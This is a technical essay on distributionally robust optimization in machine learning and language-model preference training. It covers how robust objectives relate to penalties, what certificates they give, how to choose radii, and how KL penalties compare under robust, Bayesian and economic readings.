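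With two responses, the regret objective gives the same policy as maximizing $\pi\cdot\hat r-\frac{\delta}{2}\|\pi\|^2$, which uses a familiar squared-norm penalty. This holds for every pair of rewards, including the pair that produces the 70/30 policy. With more responses, the two objectives still give the same policy whenever the threshold stops because the top response's level has reached it.

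The squared-norm and worst-case-regret policies differ when hedging gives up too much reward. For the rewards $(1.00,\,0.75,\,0.70)$, the squared norm gives the three responses probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, while regret gives 90%, 10% and 0%. If the third reward rises to 0.71, the regret policy changes to 92%, 8% and 0%, even though it still never gives the third response. Leaving aside ties, no penalty that depends only on the policy could cause this change. With such a penalty, the third reward doesn't affect the score of any policy that never gives the third response, so the best of those policies would stay the same. The third reward can affect regret because regret compares the policy with the best response, which may be one the policy never gives.

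The robust reading can thus produce objectives that you wouldn't find by going through a list of divergences. For example, the subtraction of $v^2$ in the max-min penalty follows from the correlation assumption in a few lines but would be hard to guess. However, the reading doesn't determine which problem to solve. In the language-model experiment, the same ambiguity set produced both the highest and the lowest peak reward, depending on whether the adversary maximized regret or minimized value.

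## Which guarantees survive the reduction

A robust objective guarantees that the model's expected loss will not exceed its worst case over the ambiguity set. Replacing the adversary with an equal penalty leaves this bound unchanged. Whether the bound limits the loss in practice depends on the true distribution, how the radius was chosen, what the code computed and which loss it measured.

### The premises of a certificate

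Suppose a clinic tells every patient the same expected waiting time $\theta$, and the loss is the squared error. Under the nominal distribution, which we treat as known for now, waits are exponential with a mean of 1 hour. The ordinary solution is $\theta=1$, with an expected loss of 1. An adversary who may reweight the waits within a χ² radius of 0.08 can raise that loss to 1.80. The robust solution is higher, at $\theta\approx1.18$, because the largest losses come from very long waits. Its worst-case expected loss is 1.76.

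This certificate requires the true distribution to lie in the ball. If waits stay exponential but their mean rises to 1.2 hours, the χ² divergence is 0.042 and the certificate holds. At a mean of 1.5 hours, the divergence is 0.33 and the loss of 2.35 exceeds the certificate. At 2 hours, the divergence is infinite, so no finite χ² radius would include the true distribution, although the Wasserstein distance with $p=1$ is only 1 hour. Wasserstein certificates can also degrade more gradually outside the ball. With absolute error as the loss, each hour of distance beyond the radius adds at most an hour to the bound.

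The radius has to be set by a rule based on the distributions that the bound should cover. Suppose the clinic instead tries several radii and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out waits from the same source. That radius will usually be close to zero, because $\theta=1$ is the best answer for that source. A radius tuned this way, like the penalty weight in WDPO, is the setting that worked best, and it may not cover any shift the developer is worried about. The held-out data do support an ordinary guarantee, but only for the population they came from. With 1,000 held-out examples, ten candidate models and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the chosen model's expected loss on that population is at most 0.051 above its held-out average.

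The computed worst case must also be at least as high as the real one, or the guarantee fails. In the earlier regression example with squared loss, the gradient penalty gave 4.08 when the exact worst case was 4.33. Small batches cause a similar error in KL-robust training, because the logarithm is concave. For losses of 0, 1, 1 and 2 with $\tau=1$, the log-exponential formula gives 1.24 on the whole dataset but averages only 1.00 over batches of one example. Training doesn't have to find the best model, since every $\theta$ has its own certificate, and stopping early only makes the bound looser.

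Finally, the bound has to concern a loss that matters. The clinic may care mainly about patients whose wait differs from the estimate by more than three hours. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most $1.76/9$, or about 20%. For errors of more than one hour, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which is useless. A bound on the DPO loss likewise limits how often the policy ranks two responses differently from the person who compared them, but it does not cover responses that nobody compared.

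### The same guarantee under either name

If two objectives are equal for every model, any bound proved for one holds for the other. An engineer who fits a linear model with absolute loss and a penalty of $0.1\|w\|_*$ therefore has a certificate for a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, whether or not they derived the penalty from DRO.

A model trained without any penalty also has a certificate. If its average loss is 1.0 and its weight norm is 5, its worst-case loss at radius 0.1 is 1.5. Training with the penalty might produce a model with an average loss of 1.1 and a norm of 3, whose worst-case loss is 1.4. Robust training can therefore improve the certificate, but the certificate is valid without it. With 0-1 loss, robust training may not improve the certificate, since the robust and ordinary risks rank classifiers in the same order.

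Results about penalties can also carry over to the equivalent robust methods. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, notes that lasso penalties suit problems with many inputs of which only a few matter, and that the matching Wasserstein methods therefore share this advantage. In their work on Wasserstein balls, Wu and colleagues describe an earlier generalization bound for $p=1$ whose proof relies on the equivalence with a penalty.

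Weaker equivalences preserve fewer guarantees. A one-sided upper bound still gives a valid certificate, but an equivalence only between solutions, as with RPO, gives no certificate for any other policy.

### Choosing a radius for sampling error

If the model's inputs will come from the same distribution as its training data, the only danger is an unrepresentative sample, and the radius can shrink as the dataset grows.

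The most direct way to choose the radius is to make the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. According to Wu and colleagues, this requires a radius of order $N^{-1/\max(2,n)}$ for $N$ examples in $n$ dimensions. In 10 dimensions, halving the radius requires 1,024 times as much data.

Containing the distribution is more than a generalization bound needs, however. The robust loss only has to exceed the true loss for the models under consideration. A linear model reduces each example's inputs to a single number, which leaves much less room for overfitting. If the inputs have Euclidean length at most $R$ and the weights have norm at most $B$, a standard argument from learning theory shows that the largest gap between true and average training loss, for absolute loss, has an expected value of at most

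$$\frac{2BR}{\sqrt N}.$$

A radius of $2R/\sqrt N$ adds an allowance of exactly $2RB/\sqrt N$ to the loss of a model with norm $B$. The argument for this allowance does not involve an adversary. With $R=1$ and 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.02, and a model with norm 5 gets an allowance of 0.1, however many inputs the model has. A bound that holds with high probability needs a slightly larger allowance.

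Several theorems justify a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ in this way. Wu and colleagues credit Gao with bounds that do not require linear models but apply mainly to expected losses and to $p=1$ or 2. Their own bounds require linear models but allow any $p$ and almost any measure of risk, including averages over only the worst outcomes. Both sets of bounds hold for finite datasets. Blanchet and coauthors instead choose the radius to build a confidence region for the best parameters, but their guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

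A KL or χ² ball may be unable to contain the true distribution. If waiting times are continuous, for example, every χ² ball around a finite dataset excludes the true distribution, because that distribution gives weight to waits not in the dataset. The confidence bound of Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong still holds. Lam explains that such bounds come from comparing the robust loss directly with the true loss.

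Even where a ball can contain the true distribution, requiring it to do so can make the penalty larger than necessary. If the data fall into 101 categories, a χ² ball needs a radius of about $124/n$ to contain the true shares with 95% confidence, where $n$ is now the number of examples. A one-sided 95% bound on a single model's loss needs a radius of only $2.71/n$. The larger radius makes the penalty 6.8 times as large.

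### Coverage and learning speed in DRO-REBEL

In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) study what is lost when a language model is trained on preferences using a worst case over a set of distributions that must contain the true one. They start from REBEL, which turns policy training into regression. For two responses to the same prompt, REBEL fits the change in their log-probability ratio, divided by a step size, to the difference between their rewards. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case squared error of this fit over a Wasserstein, KL or χ² ball of distributions.

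Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the robust loss on $n$ examples, and let $\theta^*$ minimize the robust loss around the true distribution. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|\le C_1\frac{L}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_n}{\alpha}}.$$

Here $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the model's output, $\alpha$ measures how sharply the robust loss curves upward around its minimum, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. $\Delta_n$ bounds the difference between the robust and ordinary losses. The theorem holds under the same assumptions about policies and data as the WDPO theorems.

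For KL and χ² balls, $\Delta_n$ grows with the square root of the radius. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Radius | $\Delta_n$ | Second error term, $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$, enough for coverage | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| $1/n^2$ | $n^{-1}$ | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with the larger radius and like $n^{-1/2}$ with the smaller one. For a Wasserstein ball, $\Delta_n$ is proportional to the radius, so the faster rate requires a radius of order $1/n$. Coverage, however, requires a radius that shrinks much more slowly in high dimensions.

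The same argument gives WDPO and KLDPO the $n^{-1/2}$ rate that their original analysis left open, but only with these tiny radii. At a χ² radius of $1/n^2$ and 1,000 examples, the robust penalty is about 3% of one standard error. For a fixed model, the robust loss would exceed the true loss in about 51% of datasets, compared with 50% for the ordinary training loss. Sahu and Wells acknowledge that DRO with such radii behaves like ordinary training and no longer guarantees coverage.

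The trade-off between coverage and accuracy appeared in a simulation with a log-linear policy and data from several groups, where the adversary could change the groups' shares. Radii of order $1/n$, calibrated for 50%, 90% or 95% coverage, achieved about the intended coverage at every sample size, but the parameter error fell at a rate close to $n^{-1/4}$. Radii of order $1/n^2$ gave a rate closer to $n^{-1/2}$, but coverage soon collapsed. With 16,000 examples, both coverage and excess worst-case risk rose steadily with the radius.

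It is doubtful that coverage forces the slower rate. Sahu and Wells list the trade-off among their proved results, but in the detailed discussion they only hypothesize that $n^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate with coverage. Their lower bound uses two artificial objectives that differ from the ordinary loss by at most $\Delta_n$ and are impossible to distinguish using any data. A χ² objective can be calculated from the data, so it isn't arbitrary in this way.

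Lam derives the error of DRO directly for smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters. The solution differs from the ordinary optimum by sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ plus a shift proportional to the square root of the divergence radius. With a radius of order $1/n$, that shift is also of order $n^{-1/2}$. In the clinic example, a radius of $2.71/n$ moves the estimate up by about $1.16/\sqrt n$, while sampling error has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The shift makes the error larger than sampling error alone, but quadrupling the data still halves it.

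A later version of *DRO-REBEL* also concludes that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency relative to ordinary REBEL. The slower rate in the simulation may be due to a limited range of sample sizes.

In tests with language models, Sahu and Wells trained on pairs ranked by the ArmoRM reward model and evaluated on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. They counted how often a trained model favored the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did:

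| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL with a χ² ball | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The gains over plain REBEL are larger than the reported uncertainty, so the method may well be useful. But the algorithms approximate the robust problem and tune the radius, so the certificate does not cover these gains.

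### Why a shrinking radius does not improve the solution

A certificate bounds a model's loss, but it doesn't show that robust training produced a better model. Lam proves that under standard conditions, no penalty or ambiguity set that shrinks to zero improves on ordinary training, to leading order in the size of the dataset. The loss must be smooth, the number of parameters must stay fixed as the dataset grows, and the data must come from the distribution on which the model will be judged. The theorem covers divergence balls, Wasserstein balls with $p=1$, ordinary regularizers and penalized Bayesian methods.

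The clinic example contains most of the proof. With $n$ recorded waits, the ordinary estimate is about $1+Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is a standard normal variable. The robust estimate is about $1+(Y+a)/\sqrt n$, with $a=1.16$ for a radius of $2.71/n$. For squared loss, the excess over the best possible loss is the squared error of the estimate, so $n$ times the excess is

$$Y^2\quad\text{for ordinary training, and}\quad Y^2+2aY+a^2\quad\text{for DRO}.$$

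The last term is always positive. The middle term averages zero for any given value of $Y^2$, because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely, so it adds only variability. The expected excess loss rises from $1/n$ to about $2.36/n$. The robust estimate is closer to the truth in the 28% of datasets where the recorded waits happen to be short, but we can't tell from the data which datasets these are.

The same argument holds with many parameters, with a quadratic form in place of the square. A penalty that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ has no effect to leading order. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias it causes dominates the error. If it shrinks at exactly the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, it adds both bias and variability, as in the example. So the expected value of any increasing convex function of the excess loss, such as its square, is at least as high as with ordinary training.

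This seems to contradict a classical result that a well-chosen ridge penalty always reduces the expected squared error. Lam reconciles the two by pointing out that the reduction is only of order $1/n^2$, while the excess loss itself is of order $1/n$. Suppose we estimate $d$ means from $n$ noisy measurements of each, with noise variance 1, and the squares of the true means add up to 1. The ordinary excess loss averages $d/n$, and the best ridge penalty lowers it to $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 measurements:

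| Number of means | Ordinary excess loss | With the best ridge penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.000999 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |

The theorem describes the first row. Language models, which have billions of parameters, are much more like the last.

### The exceptions, and other reasons to use DRO

The exceptions Lam names include high dimension and small samples. In some inventory problems, methods that search a wider class of decision rules do better than ordinary optimization at every sample size and for every value of the unknown parameters. When someone has many related problems to solve at once, pulling each solution toward a shared one can also help.

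The theorem also fails when small changes in the data cause sudden changes in the solution. Suppose one option always has a loss of 0.5, and another has a loss of 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.505. With 10,000 examples, ordinary training picks the variable option, which is slightly worse, 16% of the time. Adding a penalty of 1.645 standard errors, as χ² DRO does, lowers this to 0.4%. Duchi and Namkoong showed that in certain problems of this kind, the expected excess loss falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. But the penalty helps only if the better option is the less variable one. If the variable option had a mean of 0.495, ordinary training would still choose wrongly 16% of the time, while robust training would do so 74% of the time.

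Much of the case for DRO uses a different standard from Lam's. Van Parys and coauthors, for example, ask how often the true loss exceeds the value the method reported, which they call out-of-sample disappointment. DRO does well by that standard, and work on divergence balls shows that the right radius makes the bound about as tight as possible. Lam agrees that a reliable upper estimate can be valuable when the stakes are high. One can also compute such a bound for an ordinary model after training, as with the 1.80 for $\theta=1$.

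Gotoh, Kim and Lim defend DRO by arguing that it makes losses less variable. In the clinic example, moving $\theta$ from 1 to 1.18 raises the expected loss by 3% and lowers the variance of the loss by 16%. Smaller moves reduce the variance more for each unit of added expected loss, because the expected loss rises with the square of the move while the variance falls roughly in proportion to it. Lam replies that anyone who dislikes variable losses should build that preference into the loss function, and that the variability mostly averages out if the model handles many cases. That reply is persuasive for a clinic with thousands of patients, but less so for a one-time decision.

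### A radius for real shift

The theorem assumes that the population does not change, so Lam's list of exceptions does not include such changes. The robust estimate protects against them only if the radius stays fixed as the dataset grows. At a fixed radius of 0.08, the clinic's robust estimate approaches 1.18 hours with more data, rather than returning to 1.

Whether this helps depends on which shift occurs. If waits remain exponential, the expected losses are:

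| Mean wait after the shift | Loss at θ = 1 | Loss at θ = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 hours | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 hours | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1.2 hours | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The changes to 0.8 and 1.2 hours have the same χ² divergence, 0.042, so both are inside the ball. The robust estimate does better only when waits get longer, because longer waits have the highest losses.

More training data cannot show whether 0.08 is the right radius, because the clinic's records describe waits before the shift and would look the same whichever row of the table describes the shift correctly. Evidence about the radius has to come from elsewhere, such as records from other clinics or earlier years. If the mean has varied between 0.8 and 1.2 hours in the past, a radius of 0.042 covers that range, provided future changes resemble past ones.

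Developers of a language model can tell from new users' prompts how far the topics differ from those in the training data, but not which responses those users would prefer. To learn that, they would have to collect new comparisons, which they could then train on directly.

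## What the robust reading explains that the penalty does not

A bound proved for a penalty holds without reference to an adversary, so the robust reading has to be useful in some other way. It might help a developer decide how large a penalty should be, which penalty to use, or when to drop it. A sceptic would rightly object that one can invent an adversary for almost any penalty.

### An adversary for the letter T

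The double-conjugate formula supplies an adversary for every well-behaved convex penalty, including silly ones, so finding one is no achievement. Suppose a developer dislikes responses that begin with the letter T and subtracts $k\,p_T^2$ from the objective, where $p_T$ is the probability of such a response. Since

$$k\,p_T^2=\max_u\Big\{u\,p_T-\frac{u^2}{4k}\Big\},$$

the developer can truthfully advertise the policy as robust to a reward model that overrates responses beginning with T.

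One also cannot work out the adversary from the policy alone. With rewards of $(1,0)$, a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the KL penalty gave a 73/27 policy, and its adversary set both rewards to 0.62. A squared-norm penalty with a weight of 1.08 gives the same policy, but its adversary sets both rewards to −0.58. Brekelmans and colleagues point out more generally that one policy can correspond to many worst cases, depending on the divergence and its weight.

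Even so, describing the adversary can be informative. In the example, it immediately shows that the penalty guards only against errors about the letter T, which is a good reason to drop the penalty.

### A theorem that assumes the answer

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove a result that sounds much stronger. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy training gives a policy with the best possible worst-case performance over that set.

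The proof takes two lines. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the best worst case, and use $r=\log\pi^*$ as the training reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi^*]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose the rewards for two responses are either $(3,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The robust policy chooses the first response 25% of the time and the second 75%, which gives an expected reward of 0.75 in both cases. Entropy training finds this policy if the training rewards are $\log0.25=-1.39$ and $\log0.75=-0.29$, but finding those rewards requires solving the robust problem first. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this, and hope only that the work of solving it might be spread over several uses.

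The proof also never uses the robustness of $\pi^*$. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the entropy-regularized solution when the reward is the policy's own logarithm, and this includes a policy chosen to do as much harm as possible. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to expect robustness from entropy-regularized training on a reward chosen for other reasons.

The same paper gives a second interpretation of entropy training that involves no adversary. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, and an agent that can't remember where it has looked keeps searching until it finds the cookie. If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 80%, the agent should look there two-thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. Looking there 80% of the time takes 2.0, and an agent that always looks there will never find the cookie if it is in the right jar.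 In general, the agent should look in each place with probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the cookie is there. Entropy training produces these probabilities if the reward is half the logarithm of that belief. Someone using entropy training for this purpose would therefore choose different rewards than someone worried about reward errors, even though both would run the same algorithm.

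### Choosing a weight from a measured error

The best argument for the robust reading is that it connects the penalty to measurable quantities. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, and new ratings show that the reward model overrates these responses by 1.0 and scores the rest correctly. On the usual logistic scale, the model predicts that people will choose flattery 73% of the time when they are actually indifferent.

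The earlier bound for arbitrary errors then guarantees that the trained policy's improvement over the reference is at least its KL-penalized improvement in proxy reward, minus

$$\beta\log\big(0.99+0.01\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-0.01.$$

This allowance for flattery is 0.53 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.06 at $\beta=0.3$ and 0.007 at $\beta=1$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 removes most of the allowance, while raising it further removes little more and restricts the policy further. A developer could use this to defend a value near 0.3. With the penalty alone, the developer would have to copy someone else's $\beta$ or try several.

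In practice, people usually try several, as the developers of WDPO and RPO did.

### Matching the penalty to the error

The reading also suggests when to change the penalty's shape. In the first two-response example, the learned rewards were $(1.0,\,0.8)$, the errors could have any combined length up to 0.5, and the best policy was 65/35. Now suppose people have rated the second response many times and the first only rarely, so that the error could reach 0.5 on the first but only 0.1 on the second. If the possible errors fill an ellipse with those half-widths, the penalty becomes

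$$\sqrt{(0.5\,p)^2+(0.1\,(1-p))^2},$$

and the best policy is 12/88. It earns at least 0.72, while the old 65/35 policy could earn as little as 0.60.

Someone who sees the norm penalty as a way to keep the policy varied would have no reason to make this change, and might object that 12/88 is less varied. The penalty's formula alone does not show that the number of ratings matters.

This only works if someone knows what kind of error to expect. When the matching adversary is implausible, as it was for ridge regression, the robust reading shows only that the penalty probably works for some other reason.

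### Looking at the worst case

One can also compute the worst case and look at it. Shafiee and colleagues did this for image classification. They computed the adversary's best response to a finished classifier and the adversary's equilibrium strategy, which is the distribution that leaves even the best classifier with the highest loss. The best-response images could fool only the algorithm, while the equilibrium images could also fool a person.

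A designer can look at altered images to check whether the radius is too large, but can't make this check with a penalty weight alone. If a person can no longer tell what an altered image shows, its original label may no longer be right, and the radius probably allows larger disturbances than the designer intended.

The KL penalty does worse on this test because, at the optimum, its worst case is always that the responses are equally good, whether the prompt asks about a medical dosage or for a birthday poem.

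### Doubt or risk aversion?

Economists have had a similar dispute about investors. In the data that QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* uses, US stocks earned about 2 percentage points a quarter more than safe bonds. Tallarini showed that a standard model can match this premium, but only if investors have a risk aversion of about 50. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found risk aversion of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages for risky jobs. A person with a risk aversion of 50 would pay 8.7% of their wealth to avoid a fair coin flip that would either gain or lose them 10% of it.

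Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, describe another kind of decision maker, who distrusts the model and wants decisions that work well under a range of similar ones. Let $c_t$ be the logarithm of consumption, $\gamma=0.995$ the discount factor and $\hat P$ the nominal model of consumption growth. If an adversary may change the model at a price of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence, the value of a consumption plan is

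$$U_t=c_t+\gamma\min_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[U_{t+1}]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big\}=c_t-\gamma\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-U_{t+1}/\tau}\big].$$

Now take an investor who trusts $\hat P$ completely but has risk aversion $a$. This investor treats an uncertain future $V$ as worth $(\mathbb{E}[V^{1-a}])^{1/(1-a)}$ for certain. Writing $V=e^{(1-\gamma)U}$ turns that power average into the exponential average above, with

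$$\tau=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(a-1)}.$$

The two investors rank all the consumption plans in the model identically, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices among those plans. Economists call this observational equivalence. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* reproduces an equivalence of this kind numerically in a model of saving.

The equivalence also means that stock prices cannot confirm the robust reading, but it holds only inside the model. A fair coin has known odds, so an investor's doubts about economic growth need not affect a bet on it. The doubtful investor has a risk aversion of only 1 and would pay 0.5% of their wealth to avoid the coin flip. Lucas's evidence therefore counts against the risk-averse investor but not the doubtful one.

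### Setting the price by what data can detect

If bets on coins can't determine $\tau$, it can instead be set by how hard it would be to tell the worst-case model from the nominal one, as Barillas, Hansen and Sargent proposed. A statistician with $T$ quarters of data would pick whichever of the two models makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the average of the statistician's error rates under the two models. It is 50% if the models are identical and near zero if the data easily separate them.

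When consumption follows a random walk, the adversary lowers average growth by $w=(a-1)\sigma$ standard deviations, where $\sigma=0.5\%$ is the standard deviation of quarterly growth. The detection error probability is then $\Phi(-w\sqrt T/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 235 quarters of data and nominal growth of 0.495% a quarter, QuantEcon's figures give:

| Detection error probability | Worst-case growth per quarter | Equivalent risk aversion, random walk | Equivalent risk aversion, steady trend |
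|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.451% | 19 | 89 |
| 10% | 0.411% | 34 | 168 |
| 5% | 0.388% | 44 | 215 |
| 1% | 0.343% | 62 | 303 |

A risk aversion of 50 seems absurd, but the equivalent fear that growth is really 0.37% a quarter seems only pessimistic. The data still count against that fear, because a statistician would confuse the feared model with the original one only 3% of the time. When this detection error probability is set at 10% instead, doubt about the model accounts for about two-thirds of the observed premium per unit of risk. The method doesn't settle how small a probability is too small, but that is a question about evidence, which is more manageable than one about risk aversion.

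The last column uses a model in which consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock. Shocks then matter less to lifetime consumption, so an adversary with the same $a$ changes the model less. The value of $a$ that gives a detection error probability of 3% with a random walk gives 35% with a steady trend. An economist who interprets $a$ as risk aversion would keep it fixed when switching models, because it is a trait of the investor. One who interprets it as doubt about the model would keep the detection error probability fixed, and so would change $a$.

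The two views also differ about how the premium should change over time. With four times as much data, a growth error half as large would be just as hard to detect, so the premium due to doubt should shrink as records accumulate. More data gives no reason to expect risk aversion to shrink. The views differ about policy too. In the random-walk model, either investor would give up about 12% of consumption forever for a smooth path with the same average. For the doubtful investor, nearly all of that benefit would come from learning that the nominal model is right. Smoothing consumption after that would be worth only a quarter of 1%.

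A third investor might have no preference for robustness and simply believe that growth is 0.37%. Today's prices would look the same, but if the consumption process changed, this belief would not adjust, whereas an adversary's choice would. Data other than prices can help identify such beliefs. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* describes how Piazzesi and coauthors used surveys of professional forecasters to separate mistaken beliefs from the price of risk.

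### Detection does not set β

A developer might be able to choose $\beta$ in the same way. In the 73/27 example, the learned rewards imply that people prefer the first response 73% of the time, while the worst-case rewards, which are equal, imply 50%. The detection error probability is 22% after ten comparisons of these two responses and 4.5% after fifty.

The economists' method cannot calibrate the KL penalty from comparisons, because comparisons depend only on the difference between rewards, and the optimal policy's worst-case rewards are equal for every $\beta$. For example, they are $(0.93,\,0.93)$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $(0.51,\,0.51)$ at $\beta=10$.

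The robust reading shows the problem with using a single $\beta$ for all responses. The penalty guards against a possibility that the data have nearly excluded for responses people have compared fifty times, but may leave open for responses nobody has compared. The adversary behind RPO has to fit the comparisons, so it treats these two cases differently.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

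Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a well-known rival interpretation of the KL penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence about which responses are good. The posterior is the optimal policy, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so training with the penalty moves the policy toward the posterior.

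Their reason for the penalty applies even if the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, and they argue that this would make it a bad language model because it would have lost the variety of the original. They also value separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if the model must never curse, the target is the reference model with the cursing responses removed, and one can reach it by training or by discarding samples that curse.

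Korbak and colleagues also argue that "reinforcement learning" only redescribes this procedure. Reward maximization degenerates without a KL penalty. Generative distributional control, which minimizes a KL divergence in the other direction and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that the good results come from the divergence. By that standard, the robust reading does fairly well, since it motivates the penalty and extends to χ² and norm penalties, but it does not obviously extend to generative distributional control.

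They admit that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on hyperparameters such as $\beta$ and does not yet explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. Part of the explanation may need neither interpretation. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives an expected reward gain of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, although this describes the best policies for different values of $\beta$ rather than the course of one training run.

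*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian view but cites experiments that are awkward for both that view and the robust one. In these experiments, by Leo Gao and coauthors, an explicit KL penalty gave more proxy reward than early stopping at the same KL divergence. At equal divergence, more proxy reward means a higher robust lower bound and a policy closer to the posterior, yet the penalty gave no more true reward. Early stopping also limits divergence, so the experiments don't show that staying near the reference is useless.

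### Where the two readings part

The robust and Bayesian readings lead to the same policy as long as the reward, the reference and $\beta$ stay fixed. They lead to different decisions when something changes:

| Change | If the penalty guards against reward errors | If the penalty combines a prior with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model becomes exact | Lower β toward zero | Keep β, to preserve variety |
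| Reward models disagree about a response | Lower its reward | Raise its reward |
| The reference writes badly, but people have compared many of its responses | Keep it, because the proxy is reliable near it | Replace it with a better writer |

A developer's answers to these cases show which reading the developer holds. A developer who wants both protection and variety is using one $\beta$ to control both. A better reward model reduces the need for protection, which is a reason to lower $\beta$, but it doesn't reduce the need for variety. Separate terms would make that conflict visible.

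### Questions for a method sold as robust

- What may the adversary change, and is that what the developer is worried about?
- Which measurement determined the radius or weight, and would a different result have changed it?
- What is the worst case for the finished model, and do the data already in hand rule it out?
- Does "worst" mean the lowest reward or the largest regret, given that the same set of rewards can lead to very different policies?
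- How would the method change if the errors turned out to be larger for some responses than for others?
- Does it beat early stopping and an ordinary penalty of the same strength?
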